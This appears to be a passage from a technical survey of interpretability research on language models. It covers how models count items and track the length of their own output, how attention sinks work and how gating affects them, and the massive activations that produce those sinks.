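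They attribute this to the items being identical. After writing "20 so far", a model has to find the 21st letter, but nothing distinguishes it from the 20th or the 22nd. Even when only copying the list, both models they tested made errors after a few hundred items. When a model instead tracks objects that change places, each written step refers to an object it can find again. Reasoning let 12 of 13 models follow longer series of swaps, typically by a factor of 4.6, while counting capacity in these models rose by a factor of only 1.07.

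Reasoning does help models count items that differ. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) scattered up to 20 records, each giving a score for a city, through passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens and asked models how many records there were. Across 12 comparisons, reasoning raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points. Without reasoning, median accuracy in the shortest passages was 100% for 3 records, 30% for 10 and 0% for 20.

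Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B use attention differently when they answer directly and when they reason. When the model answers directly, certain heads attend to many records at once from the position where it writes the total. Switching these heads off changed Qwen's answer by 54.5% of the true count on average, while switching off random heads in the same layers changed it by 4%. When the model reasons, it writes out the records one by one, and just before it writes each one, some heads attend mainly to the next record in the passage.

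The internal count is also clearer in the written list. Shan and colleagues averaged the vectors for each number from 1 to 10, then matched each new vector to the closest average. In Qwen, this identified the right number 46% of the time for records in the passage and 98% of the time for records in the model's own list. In the direct mode, a linear formula could predict the running count at the records fairly well (R² of 0.91 in Qwen), but here too, moving the last record's vector along the formula's direction did not reliably raise or lower the answer.

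Writing a list does not remove every source of error, because the model can skip a record or include it twice. If each step goes wrong with probability $\gamma$, and the errors are independent, the chance of a correct list of $N$ records is

$$(1-\gamma)^N.$$

With an error rate of 2% per step, a model would get 90% of 5-record lists right but only 67% of 20-record lists. Longer passages raise $\gamma$ because each record is harder to find, and the errors compound over a long list. This fits the finding that, even with reasoning, accuracy fell when a long passage contained many records.

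Identical items become countable in the same way if someone adds landmarks. Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy*, split lists of identical words into parts with vertical bars and asked models to write the count for each part before adding them up. The parts had 6 to 9 items for smaller models and 15 to 25 for GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Pro. The share of exact answers was:

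| Model | Items | Plain list, total only | Plain list, with steps | Split list, total only | Split list, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21–30 | 13% | 11% | 13% | 61% |
| Llama3-8B | 21–30 | 49% | 34% | 5% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 91–100 | 24% | 26% | 11% | 86% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 91–100 | 20% | 60% | 79% | 91% |

For the first three models, neither splitting the list with bars nor asking for steps helped on its own. Gemini did well on split lists even when asked only for the total, perhaps because it reasons before answering.

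The resetting counter explains why splitting a list with bars can make the total less accurate when the model doesn't write out intermediate steps. In Qwen2.5-7B, the count restarts at each bar, so no item holds the total. If the model then reports the largest count it finds, it gives the size of the largest part. This mistake made up 43.6% of Llama3-8B's errors on split lists of 11 to 30 items when it wrote only the total, and 13% of Qwen's.

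When the model does write the steps, it stores each part's count at that part's last comma. One attention head in layer 22 of Qwen contributes most to carrying that count to the written number, and another head in the same layer contributes most to the total. Hasani and colleagues tested this route by swapping internal vectors between two answers. One answer had counted parts of 7, 4 and 8 items, for a total of 19, and the other had counted parts of 5, 6 and 3, for a total of 14. Swapping the vectors that held the second part's count, without changing the written numbers, should change the totals to 21 and 12. Across many such pairs, the model's answers shifted to the predicted totals.

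The vectors around each written number also carry the count, and the model uses them in the sum, so it is not only reading back the numbers it wrote. Most of the remaining errors occur earlier, when the model counts a part. Once the counts were written, Qwen added them correctly 86% of the time, and the other four models did so at least 93% of the time.

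## How models represent the length of their own output and what remains of it

A model ends an answer by writing a special token that makes the surrounding program stop. Three quantities could help determine when the model writes it: the number of tokens written so far, the number remaining before the model would stop by itself, and the number an outside limit still allows. If an answer will have 200 tokens and the model has written 150, 50 remain. If the user asked for at most 180, the limit allows only 30 more. The model can at best estimate how many tokens remain in an answer because, unlike the number of characters remaining in a line, this depends on text that does not exist yet.

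A probe trained to predict how many tokens remain may in fact rely on how many have been written. If every answer in a dataset has exactly 200 tokens, the number remaining is always 200 minus the number written, so a probe that reads only position is always right. If the lengths vary between 190 and 210, the same probe is off by at most 10. But if half the answers have 100 tokens and half have 300, then at token 50 either 50 or 250 tokens remain. A probe that reads only position has to give the same estimate in both cases, and an estimate of 150 is off by 100 each time. To separate the two quantities, researchers therefore need answers of very different lengths, and they have to either compare tokens at the same position or compare the probe with a baseline that is also given the position.

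A model can stop writing without estimating how much text remains. If it stopped with a probability of 1% at every token, it would write 100 tokens on average, and nothing inside it would indicate whether a given answer had 5 tokens left or 500. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations* that a model's internal states must contain signals about the final length because the model can determine when to stop, but this example shows that a model could stop without them. Experiments are therefore needed to establish whether language models estimate how much remains.

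### Tokens written so far

In *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked Llama, Phi-3 and Qwen2.5 models to shorten news sentences and recorded the output of several components at each new token. They then trained a small neural network to predict from these vectors how many tokens of the summary the model had written so far. The attention output of the second layer generally gave the best predictions, with an R² of up to 0.99. This is not surprising, since attention heads can count tokens by averaging. The count is spread over many coordinates, as it was in the recurrent translation system. In Llama-2-13B, the best single coordinate had an R² of only 0.11 when the prompt did not mention length, and 0.38 when it stated the length of both the sentence and the summary.

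Moon and colleagues then multiplied the most predictive coordinates by a constant while the model wrote. Positive factors tended to shorten the summary, and negative ones tended to lengthen it. In one example, the unmodified summary had 7 words. Multiplying ten coordinates by 10 reduced it to 6 words, and multiplying by −10 extended it to 19. Multiplying ten coordinates that did not predict the count left the summary unchanged. The changes in length are consistent with the model using the predictive coordinates as a count of its own text, since an exaggerated count should make it stop sooner and a reversed one should make it continue.

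However, positive factors did not shorten the summaries when the prompt gave no length or only the number of tokens to delete. Scaling also failed to control length in models with grouped-query attention, where several heads share the same keys and values, until the researchers fine-tuned them on the task. Many newer models use this kind of attention.

### Tokens still to come

In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) looked for a representation of how many tokens a model has left to write. They trained linear probes on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using two datasets of simple counting up or down and five of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions. One probe used the activations at the last token of the prompt to predict the length of the whole answer before the model had written any of it. On the five question datasets, its average error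 was 0.57 to 0.88 times that of always guessing the median length.

A second probe read every token of the answer and predicted how many tokens remained. The researchers compared it with a countdown that started from the first probe's estimate and subtracted one for each token written. The average errors for Llama-3.1-8B, in tokens, were:

| Dataset | Always guessing the median | Countdown from the prompt | Probe at every token |
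|---|---|---|---|
| Counting down from a number | 117.8 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 70.2 | 44.0 | 36.6 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 151.2 | 123.3 | 109.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 172.5 | 123.3 | 123.6 |
| OpenThoughts (long reasoning) | 187.8 | 129.1 | 131.5 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 61.1 | 60.9 | 50.1 |

Across all three models, the second probe beat the countdown by more than a token in 13 of 20 comparisons, was within a token of it in two, and did worse in five. Merzouk and colleagues conclude that in most cases the vectors gain information about the remaining length as the model writes.

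The countdown is a useful control because it uses the exact number of tokens written so far, but it ignores what that number implies about the answer's total length. In the dataset with answers of 100 and 300 tokens, a prompt estimate of 200 would give a countdown of 50 at token 150. Yet an answer that has reached token 150 must be one of the long ones, so 150 tokens remain. A predictor could learn this from position alone. Part of the probe's advantage may come from such inferences, so a regression on both position and the prompt estimate would be a stricter comparison. The results also exclude answers that had not ended after 1,024 tokens, which were 31% to 37.5% of Llama's answers on OpenThoughts.

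Unlike a countdown, the probe's estimate of how many tokens remain can rise. The researchers tested this with the word "Wait", which reasoning models often write when they reconsider a step. "Wait" occurred 55 times in 1,287 answers by Qwen3-4B to GSM8K problems. The estimate rose by an average of 72.8 tokens at "Wait", compared with an average fall of 0.7 at other tokens in similar positions. In one example, it rose from 71 to 277, although about 800 tokens actually remained.

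The estimate may have risen because the model's activations encoded that more work remained. But "Wait" usually comes before long passages, so the probe may instead have learned to add tokens whenever it detects that word. Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't distinguish between these explanations. One test would be whether the estimate rises more at "Wait" when a longer passage follows.

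The same ambiguity affects *Length Value Model* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which trains a separate language model to predict the remaining length at each token. This model's estimate tends to rise at words such as "wait", "think" and "try" and to fall at "therefore" and "clearly".

### Progress through a reasoning phase

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write a long passage of reasoning between two markers before answering. In *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025) looked for a signal of progress through this passage by labeling each token with its relative position, so token 250 of a 1,000-token passage has the value 0.25. For two models derived from DeepSeek-R1, they collected five answers to each of 30 problems per dataset and fitted a linear formula to predict a token's relative position from its last-layer vector. On new problems, the formula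 did about as well as a two-layer network. A recurrent network that read the whole sequence of vectors did better, which suggests that single tokens give a noisy estimate.

Relative position, the fraction of a passage already written, is easy to confuse with the number of tokens written or the number remaining. If most passages have similar lengths, the number of tokens written is enough on its own to predict relative position well. Wording also helps, since a passage that has reached "Final Answer" is nearly over.

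*ROM* (2026) controls for both problems, but it studies a different signal, the point at which Qwen3-8B's reasoning changes from productive to redundant. In 61 answers, the researchers compared the 20 tokens before this point with the 20 after it. Position alone could not separate the two groups, and a classifier based on words and word pairs was right 63.4% of the time. A probe of the model's vectors was right 85.9% of the time, and 84.6% after the researchers removed what the wording could explain. So the vectors contain information about the phase of the reasoning beyond position and wording, but the experiment does not show that they encode the number of tokens left.

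Budget guidance puts an estimate of the remaining length to practical use. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Thinking with Budget Guidance*, added a predictor based on BERT, an older and much smaller language model. It reads the reasoning model's vectors and, for each possible next token $y$, predicts a probability distribution for the number of reasoning tokens $L$ that would follow. If the budget still allows $b$ tokens, the program changes the probability of $y$ from $p(y)$ to

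$$p'(y) \propto p(y)\,\Pr(L \le b \mid y).$$

Suppose the model gives "Wait" a probability of 0.6 and "So" a probability of 0.4, and the reasoning would end within the budget 10% of the time after "Wait" and 80% of the time after "So". Multiplying each word's probability by its chance of ending within the budget gives 0.06 for "Wait" and 0.32 for "So". After rescaling so that the two sum to 1, "So" has a probability of 0.84. The program makes this adjustment only at the start of each paragraph.

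At least 75% of the reasoning passages stayed within their budgets. The method also preserved accuracy better than cutting the reasoning off. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, with about 2,000 reasoning tokens, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 33.3% of the problems with budget guidance and 16.7% with a cutoff. The reasoning model doesn't need to represent how many tokens it has left, because the predictor estimates the remaining length and the added program, which alone holds the budget, compares the two.

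### A plan or an estimate of difficulty

A probe can predict an answer's length without finding a plan for that answer. Long division takes more tokens than naming a capital city, so a probe that recognizes the type and difficulty of the task will often be roughly right. Merzouk and colleagues found that on GSM8K, a regression on the prompt's length and vocabulary achieved half of the prompt probe's improvement over guessing the median length. The other half requires information that these features miss, but that information could still be the problem's difficulty. Li and colleagues found that their predictor's first estimate increased with difficulty and with instructions to reason at length.

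Random sampling also limits how precisely a model can plan the length of its output before it starts writing. When Merzouk and colleagues had Llama answer each GSM8K problem ten times, the length of an answer differed from the median of the other nine by 34.8 tokens on average. The vector at the end of the prompt is the same in all ten runs, so at best it indicates a typical length for the problem. The random choices the model makes while writing determine how far each answer departs from that length. The probe's error of 42.3 tokens was not much larger than this variation between answers.

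A probe that has learned only the patterns of one dataset should fail on others. Probes trained on natural-language data beat the median guess on 29 of 44 combinations of model and new dataset. Probes trained on counting did so on only 2 of 28, probably because the number in a counting prompt fixes the length of the answer, so a probe can rely on that number alone. The natural-language probes must have learned something more general, but it may not be length itself, because a direction for difficulty or wordiness would also work on new datasets.

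Other studies have looked for the content of a plan. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used linear probes to predict the token that a model would write several steps later. In general text, the probes became less accurate with distance, and eight tokens ahead they did about as well as a guess based on word frequencies. The study found longer-range signals only in particular tasks, such as rhyming. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that how far ahead models plan depends on the task, and that predictions draw most on recent computation. A model may still have an outline that does not specify individual words. But it could also estimate that 200 tokens remain without having represented any of them, so the length probes are better evidence that a model forecasts the length of its output than that it plans the content.

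### What steering adds

Merzouk and colleagues also tried to change the length of answers by adding a multiple of the probe's direction to Llama's residual stream. Without steering, answers to GSM8K problems averaged 227 tokens. Steering at layer 24 reduced the average to 155 at the strongest negative setting in the range they selected and raised it to 283 at the strongest positive setting. The unmodified model still assigned fairly high probability to the steered text, but the researchers did not measure whether the answers were still correct.

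They chose this layer and range after trying three layers. At layer 8, a moderate push towards longer answers made them shorter, while at layer 16 the same push made 67% of answers reach the 1,024-token cutoff. They did not test random directions, so it is unclear whether the effect is specific to the probe's direction. They conclude that the direction can be used to control length, but do not conclude that the model normally uses it.

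Eisenstadt and colleagues shortened reasoning by adding their progress direction $\theta$ to the vector of the last layer. In one example, the unmodified model kept writing "Wait" and had not reached an answer after 2,048 tokens, while the steered model finished its reasoning correctly in 806. The researchers made the change after all attention layers, so that it would not alter the vectors that later tokens attend to. But this also means that hardly any computation follows it. If $U$ is the matrix that turns the last vector $h$ into a score for each possible next token, then, leaving out normalization,

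$$U(h + \alpha\theta) = Uh + \alpha\,U\theta.$$

The added term gives each word in the vocabulary a fixed bonus or penalty that doesn't depend on what the model has written so far. If the bonus favors "therefore" over "wait", the reasoning will get shorter even though the model uses no estimate of its progress. The experiment shows that the direction affects length, but it is weak evidence that the model tracks its progress internally.

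Researchers can also change length with directions that do not come from a length probe. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares examples of fast and slow thinking to find a direction that separates them, then steers reasoning along it. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2025), a direction computed from a single pair of long and short reasoning passages could lengthen or shorten a DeepSeek model's reasoning on GSM8K while maintaining accuracy. Anything that makes a model check its work more often will also make it write more, so a change in length is not enough to identify a variable for remaining length. A stronger test would copy the estimate of remaining length from one answer into another and predict where the second answer will end.

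### Requested lengths

Dunefsky and colleagues tested how closely Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct keeps to a length stated in the prompt, using requests such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'". When the requested length was below 11 words, the model almost always matched it exactly. At 24 words, its median error was still less than four words.

To find where the model stores the requested length, Dunefsky and colleagues used pairs of prompts that differed only in the number. Suppose the model begins its 7-word and 10-word sentences with the same six words. The researchers stopped the 10-word sentence after them and replaced the vector at "-word" in its prompt with the one from the 7-word prompt. This made "telescope" much more likely as the next word. The replacement worked from about layer 4 to layer 18 and had almost no effect after that, so later tokens must read the requested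 length by layer 18. This is better evidence that the model uses the stored length than the steering experiments provide, because the copied vector came from an ordinary run and had a specific predicted effect.

Three attention heads in layer 18 read from "-word" while the model writes. One produces its largest output fairly early in the sentence, another becomes active around the middle, and the third peaks at the end. Their combined output grows as the sentence approaches the requested length, for both short and long requests. The same heads match positions to lengths when the model infers a string's length from earlier strings. The keys for requested and inferred lengths also correspond closely. When the researchers matched each length's key in one kind of prompt to the most similar key in another, the matches fell close to a straight line (R² of 0.93 to 0.97).

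The researchers then built probes from the output of this layer's heads and ran them on ordinary text and chat conversations. The probes were active near the ends of tweets quoted in news articles, cells in aligned text tables, and hexadecimal codes with a fixed length of 64 characters. They also responded to the lines of haikus. These examples suggest that the model uses the heads for many kinds of countdown, but the researchers did not test this with interventions.

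Requests for longer outputs cause larger errors. *Length Value Model* tested requests for exact lengths between 32 and 1,024 tokens. Among leading commercial models, which have since been superseded, the average deviation from the requested length ranged from 66% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 135% for GPT-5.4. An answer can't be more than 100% too short, so an average above 100% means some answers were more than twice as long as requested. The models almost always met minimum lengths but often exceeded maximum ones. People more often specify words than exact token counts, so these figures may overstate the problem in ordinary use.

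Counting aids had very different effects on Qwen2.5-7B:

| Method | Passes | Average deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Request only | 1 | 71% |
| Prompt asks the model to write a countdown | 1 | 141% |
| Separate length predictor guides the choice of tokens | 1 | 44% |
| Best of eight answers | 8 | 29% |
| Program reports the token count between segments | 8 | 16% |

When the program reported the count, the deviation was roughly half that of the best of eight answers, so the improvement did not come only from extra attempts. The program's reports are exact, whereas a countdown that the model writes itself depends on the model's counting. This suggests that poor tracking of the text already written causes much of the error.

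The training method in *LARFT* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) follows from a similar diagnosis. It rewards a model for meeting a requested word count and also trains it to count the words in its own earlier answers. Even answers of the wrong length are useful for the counting exercise, because a program can supply the correct count. Across four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, scores on length-control tests rose by 20.92 points on average. The method beat the strongest alternative that used reinforcement learning by 4.59 points. Scores on general tests fell by 1.45 points.

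### Limits the model may not know

To stay within a length limit, a model needs the correct limit as well as an accurate count of its own text. If it had 50,000 tokens left but inferred that only 5,000 remained, it might rush or leave work unfinished. If it overestimated the limit, the program running it would cut it off mid-sentence.

*Length Value Model* shows that an unannounced cutoff can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. When a program stopped Qwen2.5-3B's answers to GSM8K problems at an average of about 200 tokens and counted every unfinished answer as wrong, the model solved about 6% of the problems. When the length predictor favored tokens that lead to shorter answers, the model solved about 63% at the same average length. The model could already solve many of the problems briefly, but it had no information that would lead it to do so.

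Another solution is to state the limit in the prompt and train the model to follow it. In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for correct answers and for keeping to the requested length. Users can then trade accuracy for shorter reasoning by changing a number in the prompt. The training also made short reasoning more effective. A 1.5-billion-parameter version outperformed GPT-4o when both reasoned at the same length.

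## Attention sinks: where heads look when they have nothing to do

Many attention heads put most of their attention on a token, called an attention sink, that carries almost no information about the text. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that in a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B, almost 80% of the attention goes to the marker at the start of the text. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that the sink in language models is usually the first token but can also be a delimiter or a word with little meaning. In vision transformers, it is often a patch of plain background.

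### Why a head must attend to something

The softmax function gives a head attention weights that always sum to one. Each weight $A_j$ is proportional to $e^{s_j}$, where $s_j$ is the token's score. If a head attends to nine ordinary tokens that all have a score of 0, each gets a weight of 1/9. The head then adds the full average of their value vectors (what it copies from each token) to the residual stream, even if that average isn't useful.

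If we add a sink with a score of 6, it gets a weight of 403/412, or 98%, since $e^6$ is about 403. The nine ordinary tokens share the other 2%. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing. The head can still become active, because an ordinary token with a score of 10 would take 98% of the attention and leave the sink with less than 2%.

The sink's score has to rise with the length of the text to keep the same share of attention. Among 10,000 ordinary tokens, a score of 6 would give the sink only 4% of the attention, and returning to 98% would take a score of about 13.

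*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) gave sinks their name and showed what happens without them. A model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, and keeping only the most recent ones saves memory in a long conversation. When Llama-2-13B kept only the latest 1,024 tokens of a 65,000-token book, its perplexity rose to 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 brought it down to 5.40. The meaning of those four tokens hardly mattered, since replacing them with line breaks gave 5.60.

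The damage was probably so great because, as in the worked example, deleting the sink raises the weight of each ordinary token from 0.24% to 11%, so a head that had added almost nothing now adds a full average of irrelevant tokens. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* similarly reports that every head needs a sink, based on a 2026 census of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B. The first few dozen tokens also serve as weaker anchors that keep the softmax sum at the size the model was trained with. Of the attention that does not go to sinks, 17.3% goes to function words at least 65 tokens back, which play the same role.

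The first token is a convenient sink because every later token can attend to it. Barbero and colleagues trained small models on text that always began with a start marker. Removing the marker at test time removed the sink and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Models trained without a fixed marker used whatever token came first as the sink.

### Waiting for a trigger

One account of attention sinks is that they let a head do almost nothing when the pattern it responds to is absent. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and to the start marker otherwise. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start marker the shortest, so the head makes a large change after an apostrophe and a very small one elsewhere.

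Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that a softmax head needs a sink for an idealized task of this kind. Each sequence starts with a fixed marker and contains one trigger, at a random position $j$. Separate coordinates identify the marker, the trigger and the ordinary tokens. The remaining coordinates hold random content, except at the marker, where they are zero. The required output at position $i$ is

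$$y_i = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{j-1}\displaystyle\sum_{k=2}^{j} x_k & \text{if } i=j,\\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens after the marker, and everywhere else it must output zero. By the theorem, as the worst error over all possible inputs approaches zero in a model with a single softmax layer, the attention to the marker approaches 100% at every position except the trigger, with probability as close to one as desired.

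The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the head gave substantial weight to ordinary tokens when it should output zero. Their content is random and would not reliably cancel out, so the head's output-value part would have to shrink it to almost nothing. But the head uses the same output-value part at the trigger, where it has to pass that content on. So the head must put the weight on the marker, which has no content to pass on and can have a value of zero.

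For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at one or more positions. It also covers only models with one attention head per layer and no MLP blocks or residual connections. Ran-Milo's experiments included models with several heads per layer and residual connections. In a four-layer model, most heads formed sinks, but at least one did not.

ReLU attention doesn't need a sink for this task. It replaces negative scores with zero and doesn't force the weights to sum to one, so a head can output zero by giving every token a weight of zero. Ran-Milo proved that a single ReLU attention layer can solve the task exactly with no attention on the marker, and trained ReLU models also solved it without sinks.

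### A brake on mixing

Barbero and colleagues propose another benefit, for the whole network rather than any one head. Attention mixes information between tokens, and too much mixing makes their vectors alike. Suppose each layer moved every token's vector 10% of the way towards the average of all tokens. The difference between two tokens would shrink to 3% of its original size after 32 layers, the number in Llama 3.1 8B, and to about two millionths after the 126 layers of the 405B model. If an empty sink absorbed 98% of the attention, each layer would move the vectors only 0.2% of the way, and 78% of the difference would remain after 126 layers. Real networks are less fragile than this because their MLP blocks can push vectors apart again.

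To test whether attention sinks limit mixing between tokens, researchers changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how much the vectors of other tokens changed. The change spread much further when they removed the start marker. This result fits the idea, but the model rarely or never saw text without the marker in training, so some of the spread may come from a more general breakdown.

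The account also predicts more sinks in models that are larger or trained on longer texts. In the Llama 3.1 family, 46% of heads in the 8B model give the start marker at least 80% of their attention on average, compared with 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. This trend does not favor either account, because the 405B model has about 16 times as many heads as the 8B model, and if those heads are more specialized, each will more often have nothing to do.

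Text length is more informative. Small models trained on texts of 128 tokens formed almost no sinks, while models trained on the same total amount of data in longer texts formed many. If sinks existed only to let heads do nothing, it is unclear why heads in short texts wouldn't need them too. Ran-Milo's models formed strong sinks in sequences of 16 tokens, but those models had to output almost exactly zero, which ordinary language modeling may not require.

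*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) combines the two accounts. It describes three phases: broad mixing in roughly the first fifth of the layers, strong sinks until about 85% of the way through, and more local attention at the end. In the middle phase, many heads do almost nothing, which halts the mixing. In Pythia-410M, the strength of the middle-layer sinks varied with the prompt, while the amount of early mixing hardly changed. This would make sense if the middle heads become active only when the text contains something they respond to.

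### Sinks that do nothing and sinks that broadcast

A high weight on one token does not prove that the head is idle, because the token's value vector may not be small. In that case the head adds nearly the same vector to every token that attends to the sink. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, call this a broadcast and show how to tell the two cases apart in vision transformers:

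| | Idle head | Broadcasting head |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the sink's value vector | Near zero | Similar to other tokens |
| Head's output | Near zero | Nearly the same direction at every token |
| Effect of setting the sink's value to zero | Small | Large |
| Effect of inserting an ordinary token's value | Large | Large |
| Main location in DINOv2-G | Early to middle layers | Deeper layers |

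Both kinds occur in the same model, and sinks concentrate in particular heads. In the related DINOv2-L, some heads have a sink for nearly 80% of images, while neighboring heads never have one.

These tests distinguish idle heads from broadcasting ones, but not the trigger account from the mixing account. An idle head fits both accounts. A broadcasting head does not fit the trigger account, which requires an output near zero, but it can still limit mixing because, as Fesser and colleagues point out, adding the same vector to every token leaves the differences between tokens unchanged.

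The apostrophe head in Gemma fits the description of an idle head, since its sink has a very short value vector. It is unclear how many other heads in language models do, because the vision results may not carry over. In a vision transformer, every patch can attend to every other, so a sink could collect information about the whole image and then broadcast it. The first token of a left-to-right language model can attend only to itself, so it has no information about the rest of the text to broadcast. Even in the vision models, what the sinks broadcast was mostly constant across images, since replacing a sink's value with the one from a different image had much less effect than replacing it with an ordinary value.

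### Gates and learned sink terms

If heads use sinks to do nothing, giving them another way to do so should make sinks disappear. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply a head's output $y_i$ by a gate,

$$y_i' = y_i \odot \sigma(x_i W),$$

where $x_i$ is the vector of the current token, $W$ is a learned matrix and $\sigma$ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1. The symbol $\odot$ means that each coordinate has its own gate. A head can now produce almost nothing by closing the gate, wherever its attention goes. The researchers trained 15-billion-parameter models with several versions:

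| Gate | Attention to first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| Separate for each head and coordinate | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| One number per head | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| Applied to the values before averaging | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| Learned, but the same for every token | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| Unable to close below 0.5 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

The sink nearly disappears only when each head has its own gate, the gate depends on the current token, and the gate can close. This is strong evidence for the trigger account, because a head needs all three properties to switch itself on and off. The gate that can't close is an especially good control because it adds the same components but leaves the sink almost intact.

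That version kept nearly half of the best gate's improvement in perplexity, so removing the sink is not the only reason gating improves performance. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the gate's nonlinearity, which lets a head compute more than a weighted average followed by a linear map. The best gate also raised the MMLU score from 58.8% to 60.8% and made training more stable.

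The difference is clearer on long texts. On the RULER benchmark, smaller models with and without gates scored about the same at 32,000 tokens, a length they had been trained on. After Qiu and colleagues stretched the position encoding to cover 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ordinary one 31.7. They suspect that the ordinary model's sinks did not adapt to the changed encoding.

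Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, found that when many tokens attend to one sink, their outputs share a common pattern, which the gate weakens more than other patterns. Qwen3-Next uses such a gate, and so does Kimi K3 in the layers that still use full attention, according to Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*. Gating did not have the published effect in their own experiments, but their models had only about a million parameters, so this is weak evidence about large ones.

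Gating may not remove every kind of sink. When Fesser and colleagues added gates to a vision transformer, idle sinks fell from 0.25 to 0.00 per image, but broadcasting sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. Qiu and colleagues' figures cover only attention to the first token, so they would not include a sink that formed elsewhere.

Another remedy puts the sink inside the softmax. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each head in these models has a learned term in the denominator:

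$$A_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{b} + \sum_k e^{s_k}}.$$

With $b = 6$ and nine ordinary tokens with scores of 0, the tokens again share about 2% of the attention. The other 98% belongs to no token, and the model discards it without rescaling the rest, as *Heads of Security* (2026) describes. The larger model outperformed OpenAI's o3-mini on the company's main benchmarks, so a model can perform well with this term, but the comparison doesn't isolate the term's effect.

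The term does not remove all sinks either. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still found sinks at the start marker in the middle layers of gpt-oss. This may be because the term has no value vector, so a head can't use it to add a constant to the stream. Xiao and colleagues had seen a similar limit when they trained a 160-million-parameter model with $b$ fixed at 0. Its perplexity was 29,214 without the first tokens in memory and 19.90 with one of them.

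The extra term may also have to be specific to each head. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) gave models learned keys that belong to no token, and these became the sink. When all heads in a layer shared the same learned keys and values, the sink moved back to the first token. Similarly, a gate shared by all heads left much of the sink in place.

### Necessary for some tasks, not for every model

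Models that do well without sinks don't contradict the theorem, because they don't meet its assumptions. Ran-Milo notes that the proof extends to other kinds of attention if the weights on the tokens always sum to at least some positive constant, and if adding a token never raises the weight of another. The learned term in gpt-oss breaks the first condition, since the weights on real tokens can sum to almost zero. A gate keeps the weights the same but changes the output afterwards, and Ran-Milo explicitly excludes gated models from the claim.

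Ordinary softmax models can also work well without sinks if their task is less strict than the theorem's. Barbero and colleagues' models trained on 128-token texts had almost no sinks, yet their validation loss was comparable to that of the models with sinks. The theorem shows that a plain softmax head needs a sink to keep its output close to zero on every possible input. But a good language model may not need such heads, since it could predict well despite a small unwanted contribution from a head, or cancel that contribution in a later layer.

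### What a sink token represents

In GPT-2, the attention sink at the first token depends almost entirely on that token's position. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, set the first token's own vector to zero and kept its position vector. The sink retained 99.7% of its usual attention. When they instead replaced the position vector with that of the second token, only 3% remained. Sinks form differently in other models, some of which have no position vectors.

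The amount of attention a sink receives can be more informative than the sink itself. In the apostrophe head, that amount shows whether the previous token was an apostrophe. In the small counting transformers of Behrens and colleagues, the start marker's share of attention served as the counter, although the marker was the same in every sequence.

Heads can attend by default to a token that also carries information. Haiku's counting heads, for example, default to the last newline, which stores the length of its line.

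## Massive activations: how a few huge values build the sinks

To serve as an attention sink, a token has to get a high attention score from many heads in every text, whatever the token is. In many models, a few of the thousands of coordinates in the sink's vector hold values thousands of times larger than the rest, which makes it easy for the token to get these high scores. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) described these values systematically and named them in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*.

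A value counts as a massive activation if its size exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median at that layer. In a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, the two largest values were 2,622 and 1,547, while the median was 0.2. For a short sentence, the layer's output has about 40,000 values, of which at most four are massive. The massive values always occur in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first period or newline. LLaMA2-13B has them only at the first token, while Mixtral-8x7B also has them at words such as "and" and "of".

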